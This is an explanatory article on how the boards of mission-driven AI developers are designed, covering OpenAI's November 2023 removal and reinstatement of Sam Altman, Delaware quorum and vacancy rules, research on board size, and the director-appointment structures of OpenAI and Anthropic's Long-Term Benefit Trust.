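# Designing the Boards of Mission-Driven AI Developers: Lessons from OpenAI's 2023 Crisis and After

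## What these boards are for, and what happened in November 2023

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems answer, at least on paper, to a body with a public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The people who set up these arrangements expected commercial pressure to conflict with safety or the public interest at some point, and they wanted someone other than an investor to have the legal power to decide what to do when that happened.

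The controlling board of a mission-driven AI developer is the body with the final legal power to appoint and remove the people who run the company, even if it sits in a separate nonprofit or trust. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's controlling board used this power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board.

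### What a board does, and what its directors owe

Directors choose the chief executive, set his or her pay, approve the largest decisions (such as a merger or a new share issue) and watch over the main risks, but they do not run the organisation from day to day. They act by vote, so a single director has almost no authority. The chief executive is legally the board's delegate. The lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson put this point first in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog. They wrote that corporate law does not generally recognise an all-powerful chief executive whom the board merely advises.

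Every director has two duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and consider a decision carefully before making it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the organisation, without favouring their own interests or those of their friends and employers. American judges seldom overturn a decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith, even if it turned out badly, so these duties affect how directors decide more than what they decide. An organisation's legal form affects what its directors must be loyal to and who can sue when a director is disloyal.

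In an ordinary company, directors owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. The stockholders elect them, can vote them out, and can sue on the company's behalf.

A nonprofit has no owners. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that its directors owe their duties to the organisation in light of its charitable purposes. Because there are no stockholders to sue, enforcing those duties falls mainly to the state attorney general, who supervises charities. A nonprofit may own a for-profit subsidiary and use it to raise capital, but the directors must still judge that subsidiary by what it does for the charitable purpose, and they may lawfully make decisions that cost investors a great deal of money.

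OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On that reading, the mission could continue without the company. Peregrine and his co-authors left open whether even the destruction of OpenAI could have been consistent with its board's mission.

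A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. OpenAI's for-profit arm, OpenAI Group, has been a PBC since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, must advance its mission and consider all its stakeholders. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't rank them, so a director who sides with the stockholders in a hard case has probably not breached it. In Delaware, where American companies of this kind commonly incorporate, only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the duty. Directors of a PBC are therefore free to favour the mission but face little legal compulsion to do so, so it matters a good deal who appoints them.

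A purpose trust is one way to settle that. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no such people, so its founders usually name somebody to enforce the terms. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust. Its trustees hold special shares that let them elect most of the company's directors, and they leave those directors and the managers to run the company.

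### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited them. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

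The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the group through a chain of entities, which Aprill and colleagues traced using tax filings and OpenAI's website. It was the sole member of OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that managed the two entities below it. One was OpenAI LP, a limited partnership in which outside investors and employees bought stakes. The other was OpenAI LLC, in which the partnership held the majority and Microsoft held 49%. In a limited partnership, the investors supply money and the general partner makes the decisions. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner, so the nonprofit's directors had final authority over the whole group.

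Investors signed terms consistent with this. They agreed that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and they read a warning that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, which included every decision about payouts. Investors, including Microsoft, had no seats on the board. One commentator told Fortune (2023) that it was very unusual for people who provided so much capital to have no say in its use or oversight of it.

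Few outsiders could hold the board itself to its purpose. Delaware's attorney general had the clearest authority, and California's perhaps had some, since OpenAI does much of its business there. But Aprill and colleagues described Delaware as "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits, and noted that the federal tax authorities generally care much more whether a charity serves some valid purpose than whether it serves the one its founders wrote down. In practice, whether the board kept to its purpose depended almost entirely on its members.

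### 17 to 22 November 2023

After several departures, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (the chair) and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call that the board was removing him, and the public learned within the hour. OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them and that this made it harder for them to do their job. The directors gave no examples and no vote count, but the count can be inferred. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove a colleague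 by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. That required four of the six directors, and Brockman heard of the decision only afterwards, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner must all have agreed.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep his job at the company. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, and three senior researchers also resigned.

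By Saturday the directors were already discussing Altman's return, and on Sunday 19 November he and Brockman came to the company's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Neither appointee gave the board much support. Murati had pressed for Altman's reinstatement while she held the post, and Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter recounted in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

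On Monday 20 November Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research team of their own. The same day 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and publicly apologised for his part in the removal.

Staff, investors and Microsoft were pressing for Altman's return. The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday 21 November, and by the next day he was chief executive again. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Before the end of the month, Microsoft had secured a non-voting observer seat on the board.

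### How the evidence came out

At first the public knew little beyond the phrase about candour. On 29 November 2023 Toner wrote that the decision had concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and denied that the board had acted to slow OpenAI's work. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but did not release a written report. Toner gave a fuller account that May, saying that Altman had withheld information from the directors and given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

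Much of the rest came out through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018 and later launched a rival developer, xAI, sued Altman, Brockman and the company. He alleged that they had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. Depositions (sworn questioning before trial) and internal messages entered the court file. At the trial, in Oakland in April and May 2026, jurors heard from Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and from Toner and McCauley on why they had voted as they did (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Sworn and cross-examined testimony is better evidence than an interview, but most of these witnesses had a reputation, a fortune or both at stake, and they were recalling events from more than two years earlier.

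Fortune (2026) reported just before the trial that two of the 26 claims in Musk's complaint had survived, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman's removal from the board. On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's (2026) report of the verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims.

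The jury decided only that Musk's claims were out of time. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, explains that the verdict form required jurors to say first whether each claim was out of time and, if so, to skip the question of whether any breach or unjust enrichment had occurred. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not reach the allegation that Microsoft had aided a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff. The verdict closed only the first phase of the case. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims continue, with a mediator in place since July 2026. Musk has said that he will appeal, but he had filed no notice by mid-August.

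The case produced a good deal of evidence about OpenAI's governance, but OpenAI won on a question of dates, and the court did not rule on how it was governed. The court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders stayed true to the charitable purpose as the business grew, or how far a nonprofit's directors may, or must, put a mission ahead of investors. Altman's removal was never on trial, and no judge or jury has found that the four directors were right or wrong. The court also did not endorse the structure OpenAI had in 2023 or the one it has now.

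### Who wants to change these boards, and which parts

State attorneys general have had more direct influence on OpenAI's structure than the trial has. At the start of 2025, OpenAI was planning to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC, because investors who could supply the capital it now needed wanted conventional shares with no cap on returns. In May, it promised that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the change in October, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The OpenAI Foundation now owns 26% of OpenAI Group, but its special voting rights let it appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time.

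Other would-be reformers can only persuade. They include former directors such as Toner, who speak from having tried to supervise a chief executive, and campaigners such as the signatories of the Not For Private Gain letter, who argue that the duty to the public is legally enforceable. Practising lawyers and governance scholars tend towards procedure: Peregrine and his co-authors, for example, want senior executives to report to the board on AI safety through a formal internal channel. Scholars of nonprofit law, Aprill and colleagues among them, worry more about who will step in if the directors themselves lose sight of the purpose. Between them, reformers have proposed changes to these parts of a board:

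- its size, and the quorum, meaning the number of directors who must take part for a decision to be valid
- who appoints and removes the directors
- the directors' independence from the company, its investors and its chief executive
- whether the chief executive and other officers should sit on it
- its technical expertise, and any committee with authority over safety
- what directors can find out without management's consent
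- how it investigates a chief executive before acting
- how it explains a removal to staff, investors and the public
- who stands ready to take over

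## Board size, quorum and empty seats

At the start of 2023 OpenAI's board had nine directors. By the autumn it had six, because three directors from outside the company had left and the others could not agree on replacements. These vacancies changed how many votes it took to remove Altman and who had to cast them.

### The departures of 2023

Three of the nine directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The other six were outsiders only in the sense that they did not work there. They were D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and the three who would leave: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas.

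Hoffman was the first to leave, announcing in March 2023 that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict, since he had also co-founded a rival developer, Inflection AI. According to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board*, Altman had insisted that he leave. Loeber's *A timeline of the OpenAI board* dates his departure to January 2023. Zilis served from 2020 to 2023, according to Piedmont Exedra's trial report *Musk v. Altman*, and voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment before she left in March. Hurd left that summer, while he was running for the Republican presidential nomination.

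OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. After Hurd left, the board had three employees and three outsiders. A new director needed four votes, so either group could block any candidate, and each had a reason to prefer an empty seat to a director who would side with the other. Willison, in *Before Altman's ouster, OpenAI's board was divided and feuding*, summarised New York Times reporting that the directors had been fighting for over a year, including about who should replace departed members. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) claims that Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked AI safety candidates whom other directors wanted, including one from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. But this is a second-hand summary that misspells the names of both the candidate and a director, so it is weak evidence of who blocked whom. It is better supported that the directors disagreed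 for a long time and the seats stayed empty.

In the autumn of 2023 the board nearly lost another outsider, Toner, after Altman objected to a research paper she had co-written and spoke to other directors about whether she should resign. People familiar with those conversations told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that he misrepresented some directors' views to others. If Toner had left, the three employees would have had a majority on a five-member board and could have filled every vacancy without an outsider's vote. They could therefore have chosen four new directors if the board was to return to nine.

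### Delaware's default rules

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. The state's General Corporation Law sets default rules that a corporation's own documents can change, and it allows a board to have as few as one member.

The default quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, and lawyers usually include empty authorised seats in that total. Bylaws can lower the quorum to one third of the total, and a nonprofit's certificate of incorporation can lower it further. Once a quorum is present, a motion needs the votes of a majority of the directors at the meeting, so a tied motion fails. A director with a conflict of interest can count towards the quorum.

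Directors can also act by written consent without a meeting, but by default every director must sign. That default would have prevented a surprise removal by written consent at OpenAI, because Altman and Brockman would have had to sign too, but OpenAI's bylaws required only a majority. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) quoted the governance lecturer Evan Epstein asking how the board could be meeting at all if its chairman didn't know, but the bylaws allowed a majority to act without a meeting.

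The statute leaves the notice period for board meetings to the bylaws. Courts expect every director to receive notice of a special meeting, but a regular meeting needs no advance agenda. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to warn a chief executive, who was also a director, that they planned to dismiss him at a regular meeting. It also held that deceiving a director can make a board decision voidable, meaning that a court may set it aside, but that this chief executive had lost the right to challenge his removal by going along with it for months.

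A majority of the directors still in office can fill vacancies, even if those directors are too few for a quorum. This prevents a shrunken board from becoming permanently unable to act, but it does not help an evenly split board.

### Counting the votes

Removing Altman took four of the six votes on OpenAI's board, so the three outsiders needed one of his colleagues, and Sutskever was the only realistic candidate. Sutskever cast the fourth vote and changed his mind three days later, after Altman had already been removed.

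A board of nine with six outsiders would have needed five votes, so five outsiders could have acted without any employee, even if the sixth had dissented. The table shows what happens as that board loses outsiders. It assumes that everyone still eligible takes part and that the quorum is a majority of authorised seats, which is four for the board of six and five for the board of nine.

| Board | Directors voting | Votes needed | Outsiders voting | Can outsiders carry the vote alone? | Can outsiders form a quorum alone? |
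|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six seats, all filled | 6 | 4 | 3 | No, they need one employee | No |
| Nine seats, all filled | 9 | 5 | 6 | Yes, with one vote to spare | Yes |
| Nine seats, one outsider recused | 8 | 5 | 5 | Yes, if unanimous | Yes |
| Nine seats, one outsider resigned | 8 | 5 | 5 | Yes, if unanimous | Yes, if all attend |
| Nine seats, two outsiders resigned | 7 | 4 | 4 | Yes, if unanimous | No |
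| Nine seats, three outsiders resigned | 6 | 4 | 3 | No | No |

If one outsider resigns or is recused, only one of the remaining five has to side with the three employees for the vote to tie at 4–4 and the chief executive to stay. After a second resignation, the outsiders still outnumber the employees by four to three, but the employees can prevent a meeting by staying away, because four directors are not a quorum of nine. OpenAI's bylaws avoided this problem by allowing a majority to act in writing. Without that provision, and with nine seats still authorised, Altman and Brockman could have blocked the decision by not attending.

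A chief executive's recusal can reduce the number of votes needed to remove him. If Altman had left a meeting of all six directors before the vote, the three outsiders would have been a majority of the remaining five and could have removed him without Sutskever. If he had stayed and abstained, the motion would still have needed four votes, because the default rule counts the directors present. A recusal rule should therefore specify whether the recused director counts as present when the majority is calculated.

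The vacancies helped Altman by leaving the outside directors dependent on an insider, but they also hurt him by cutting the number of votes needed to remove him from five to four. On a full board, the four directors who removed him would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. Semafor suggested that the smaller board put Altman at a disadvantage, and that Hoffman, had he stayed, might have had the stature to stop the removal. Nobody can know how the three would have voted, but a nine-seat board would have protected the mission better only if its additional members had been willing to act on the same evidence.

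The departure of Altman and Brockman on the evening of 17 November left four directors, as Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman* reported. Under the default rule on vacancies, any three of them could now have filled the empty seats, which the board had disagreed about for months. But they had no new directors ready. Two days later, with staff and executives demanding their resignation, they were still vetting candidates, according to Fortune.

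### What studies of board size measure

Most research on board size is about whether companies with larger boards are worth more. In *Higher Market Valuation of Companies with a Small Board of Directors* (1996), the economist David Yermack studied 452 large American industrial companies from 1984 to 1991. He compared board size with Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, and found lower values at companies with larger boards. He measured board size on a logarithmic scale, so in his model the loss in value between six directors and twelve is the same as between twelve and twenty-four. In *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* (1998), Theodore Eisenberg, Stefan Sundgren and Martin Wells found a similar pattern in the profits of about 900 small Finnish firms.

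By contrast, Dan Dalton and colleagues found a positive correlation of about 0.13 between board size and financial performance in *Number of Directors and Financial Performance* (1999), which pooled 131 samples covering 20,620 observations. Board size therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in performance. *Boards: Does One Size Fit All?* (2008), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, offers a partial explanation for the conflicting findings. Using roughly 8,000 yearly observations of American companies, it found that company value rose with board size at complex companies, which need more advice, and fell with board size at simple ones.

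These are all correlations, and a company in trouble may change its board because of the trouble. German law allows a cleaner test because it requires supervisory boards of 12, 16 or 20 members at many large companies, depending on the number of employees. In *Does Board Size Matter?*, Dirk Jenter, Thomas Schmid and Daniel Urban used those employee thresholds and found that requiring a larger board lowered performance and value. But the effect of going from 12 members to 16 is weak evidence for what happens when a board grows from six to nine.

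Rajesh Aggarwal, Mark Evans and Dhananjay Nanda found in *Nonprofit Boards* (2012) that nonprofits with more programmes had larger boards. Larger boards were associated with more spending on programmes, better fundraising and weaker links between managers' pay and performance. Charities often recruit directors partly because they can give or raise money, so some of the fundraising result may reflect who joins large boards rather than how well those boards supervise.

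These findings don't transfer easily to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the studies measure success by profits and market value, which a board may reduce by delaying a dangerous product. The studies also count directors without recording which of them answer to management, and the vote table above depends almost entirely on that. Yermack's most relevant finding, though a secondary one, is that poor performance was more likely to lead to the chief executive's dismissal at companies with small boards. This suggests that small boards find it easier to act, although the performance in question was financial.

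Practitioners mostly favour larger boards. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 boards, told MacLellan that companies always do better with a larger board that has a mix of experience. That "always" is much stronger than the studies support. It is safer to infer that a controlling board needs enough outsiders to keep functioning despite a resignation and a dissent, and that each director beyond that number makes it harder to agree and to keep sensitive discussions private.

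### How OpenAI and Anthropic have filled their seats

The settlement of November 2023 left OpenAI with three directors. On a board of three, two directors make a quorum and can decide anything if they agree. The recruiter Patricia Lenkov said the board was too thin, because a board needs people who will raise counterpoints (MacLellan, 2023, *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*). OpenAI had described this board as initial, and enlarged it to seven in March 2024. In July 2026, two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

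Their arrival reportedly brought the board to ten directors. If all ten vote, removing the chief executive takes six votes. Altman regained a seat in 2024, and if he is the only executive on the board, the nine outsiders could remove him even if three of them disagreed. Formally, this puts the outsiders in a far stronger position than in 2023. But a 5–5 vote is possible and would leave the chief executive in place.

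Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the right to elect directors, but the seats have filled slowly. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. The first director it chose, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed only four directors after he joined: Kreps, two founders and an investor's representative. The Trust next appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

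The Trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board, which by then had seven seats. This was more than two and a half years after the Trust was created, though the planned phase-in accounts for part of that wait.

The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, which left three Trust-elected directors and three others. In October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported that the seat was still vacant and that, under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties. He could do so only if he was himself a director and had no conflict in the matter. One empty seat had therefore turned a 4–3 majority for the Trust's appointees into a 3–3 split, with the casting vote held by the person they were meant to oversee. (He could hardly have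 used it in a vote on his own job, but then the tie would have kept him in office anyway.)

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. That wording counts empty seats as well as filled ones. In November, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* still named only six directors. After the share sale, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the Trust could appoint four of seven directors, which does not show that it had done so.

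The Trust has also been short of trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". Richard Fontaine joined in mid-2025. In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, but two founding trustees left (Anthropic, 2026), so the Trust was back to three. It still had three when Kreps resigned.

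The economist Ben Bernanke brought the Trust to four members in July. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left in August to take a job at Anthropic and that the physicist Christopher Stubbs filled one of the two open places in October. On this record, the Trust had not had its full five members since December 2023. A four-member body can also split evenly over whom to appoint.

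At OpenAI, filling a board seat required agreement between two camps. Anthropic's Trust can elect its directors without a vote from the company's founders or investors, so a hostile faction on the board does not obviously explain the delay in filling seats. Suitable people are scarce and tend to have other roles that conflict. Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with his work at the research organisation RAND, and Christiano took a government post in AI safety. But these difficulties were predictable, and a procedure for filling seats should allow for them.

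### Remedies and their costs

A minimum size is the simplest remedy. The bylaws could require at least seven directors and allow a smaller board only to fill seats and handle emergencies. This would give everyone a reason to fill vacancies quickly, but a small group of directors who expected to lose a vote could stop the board from acting by resigning just beforehand. A minimum number of outside directors would work better than a minimum total, because a board can reach seven by adding executives.

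An odd number of seats prevents ties only while every seat is full and every director votes. Anthropic's board went from seven directors to six when one resigned. Some boards give the chair a casting vote instead, which settles ties but makes the choice of chair much more important. Anthropic's certificate gave that vote to the chief executive, which is hard to reconcile with a board that exists partly to supervise him.

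Deadlines address vacancies more directly. A 90-day deadline for filling each seat would have passed at Anthropic in August 2026, and at OpenAI for at least two of the three seats before November 2023. But a rushed search may produce a weaker director or one whose conflicts nobody has examined properly. A deadline also achieves little unless missing it has a consequence.

A reserve list could make a short deadline for filling vacancies realistic. The board would approve and rank several vetted people during a calm period, then call on the first one available when a seat fell vacant. Directors might find it easier to compromise in advance, because they would not yet know whose seat they would be filling. OpenAI's four remaining directors would have benefited from such a list on the night of 17 November. However, lists go out of date quickly in this industry as people change jobs, invest in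 competitors or lose interest, so the board would have to check the names at least once a year. A divided board might also fail to agree on a list.

To deal with that last case, a court, a retired judge or some other named outside body could choose the director if the deadline passed. Delaware law has a loosely similar remedy, which lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian for a corporation whose directors are hopelessly divided. But stockholders are the usual applicants, and a nonprofit without voting members may have no equivalent. Naming an appointer in the bylaws would avoid this problem, but it would give real power to someone who may know little about AI. It would also change how the directors bargain, because a faction that expected the appointer to favour its side would have a strong incentive to let the deadline pass.

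## Who appoints and removes the directors

Whoever chooses the directors of a mission-driven company probably has more influence over its mission than whoever wrote it. The law gives the directors of a nonprofit or a PBC wide latitude, so the main check on them is the power to appoint and remove them. OpenAI and Anthropic have assigned that power in three ways. Until October 2025, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit chose their own successors and had final authority over the whole corporate group. Since then, the nonprofit has appointed the directors of a separate PBC. At Anthropic, an outside trust elects a majority of the directors, and the founders control the vote for the rest.

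### OpenAI until October 2025

A board is self-perpetuating when its directors choose their own successors. OpenAI's nonprofit had no stockholders, so its directors did everything that stockholders do in an ordinary company. They found candidates, elected them, and could remove one another by majority vote. Under Delaware's default rule, directors serve until they resign, are replaced or are removed. They never have to seek re-election unless the bylaws set a shorter term. The nonprofit also had no members, so its directors could rewrite the bylaws themselves.

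This arrangement deliberately denied investors a vote on who governed the company. But the people who wanted Altman back in November 2023 needed only to persuade four directors, who had the legal power to hand over the board. Directors of an ordinary company who come under pressure can answer that the stockholders elected them, and can call a meeting to test their support. OpenAI's directors had no electorate to appeal to, and when three of the four agreed to leave, the transfer of control was lawful.

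### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said in a statement that she did not object, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding in which OpenAI made commitments about the nonprofit's continuing control. The OpenAI Foundation's directors still choose their own successors. The Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, who choose the chief executive.

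Under Delaware's statement, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors. It can also remove them at any time, without waiting for an annual meeting or proving misconduct. Both powers come from special voting rights rather than the size of the Foundation's stake, so the Group can issue more shares without automatically weakening them.

The other investors are still stockholders, and Delaware law by default gives stockholders a vote on mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets and amendments to its charter. The board must approve each of these before the stockholders vote, and an amendment that would harm the special rights of one class of shares also needs that class's approval. Under these default rules, investors could block a merger that the Foundation's appointees wanted, but they could not force one through or vote away the Foundation's powers.

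Jennings also secured advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance. This is weaker than a right of consent, since OpenAI can go ahead without her approval, but it lets her threaten to sue while a change is still easy to stop. A court may be reluctant to unwind a restructuring after investors have put in money because of it.

The new structure has a safeguard that the 2023 structure lacked, because the Foundation could replace the Group's directors if investors and staff pressed them into abandoning the mission. This works only if the two boards have different members, and at OpenAI they have mostly the same ones. Neither attorney general took the right to nominate a Foundation director in the settlement, so the Foundation's board still chooses its own members, and a campaign like that of November 2023 could still succeed by persuading a handful of them to resign.

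### Anthropic's shares and the seats they control

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company now has five classes of stock, listed on the cover of the filing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
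|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and most other stockholders | General stockholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the authorised directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders, the Founder LLC | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
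| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors through its single Class T share. Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which the Class F share gives the founders a majority. Before the listing, according to loops, holders of common stock elected two of these three directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected the third, Yasmin Razavi. The founders therefore now have the deciding vote on a seat that investors used to fill.

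Each continuing founder has one vote in the Founder LLC, as Financial Express explained, and a majority directs how the Class F share votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The seven founders together own about 10% of the company, according to an estimate in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Their holdings are nearly equal, so any four founders own about 6% between them, and those four can decide an ordinary stockholder vote. If the founders deadlock, the Class F share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes, so the other stockholders decide the outcome.

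The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven successive drafts of Anthropic's filing. The first draft had no founder share. Anthropic added it later with no expiry date, though the founders lose it once too few of them remain. The Legal 500 concluded that the arrangement constrains stockholders in two ways, because the Trust picks the board and the founders control the vote.

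By default, an amendment to Anthropic's charter needs the approval of the board and then of the stockholders. Directors elected by the Trust can therefore refuse to propose an amendment that the founders want, and the founders can vote down one that those directors propose. Delaware stockholders can amend bylaws without the board, so the founders could change Anthropic's bylaws alone unless its documents require a larger majority. Companies usually put their rules on notice and quorum in the bylaws.

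In 2023, four OpenAI directors removed Altman from his job and from the board in one vote. The division of board seats at Anthropic would make a dismissal there different. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, written shortly after Altman's return, quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee. The four directors elected by the Trust can remove them, if all four seats are full and the four agree. If they were unwilling, the trustees could replace them with willing directors, but that would take two decisions by two bodies and give everyone time to object. Even then, Dario Amodei would stay on the board, because the Trust does not fill his seat.

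### How the trustees are chosen

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023, and the trustees have since elected their successors to one-year terms. The Trust is therefore self-perpetuating too. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has moved the problem of self-selection from the company's board to the body that appoints its directors.

One-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has lost interest or acquired a conflict. They also leave each trustee dependent on the others, who can remove a dissenter by not renewing that person's term. This danger is greater when the Trust has fewer members. It had three for much of the first half of 2026, so if it acts by majority, two people could have decided who joined them and who filled four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board.

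Besides electing directors, the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks, according to Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment. This contact should help trustees learn which directors the company needs, but it may also lead them to see the company much as its managers do.

The table compares the three designs. Where Anthropic's documents may depart from Delaware's defaults, it gives the default.

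| | OpenAI's nonprofit, until October 2025 | OpenAI Group, since October 2025 | Anthropic, since its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The sitting directors | The Foundation | The Trust elects four; stockholders, led by the founders, elect three |
| Who can remove them without cause | A majority of the directors | The Foundation, at any time | The Trust for its four; stockholders for the other three |
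| Who chooses those who choose | The same directors | The Foundation's directors choose their own successors | The trustees choose their own successors; the founders hold Class F by right |
| Who can change the rules | The directors | The board and stockholders, with a separate vote to protect the Foundation's special rights | The board and stockholders, with a separate vote to protect Class T, subject to any override |

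### Who can amend or end the Trust's powers

On Delaware's default rules alone, the Trust would be very hard to dislodge. A board with a majority of Trust-elected directors would have to propose the amendment, and the Trust, as the only holder of Class T, would have to approve it. (An empty Class T seat weakens the first of these protections, though not the second.)

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it called it an experiment and deliberately left stockholders a way to change it. Under "failsafe" provisions, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained seats, because Anthropic reasoned that by then the design would need less adjustment and more would be at stake in changing it.

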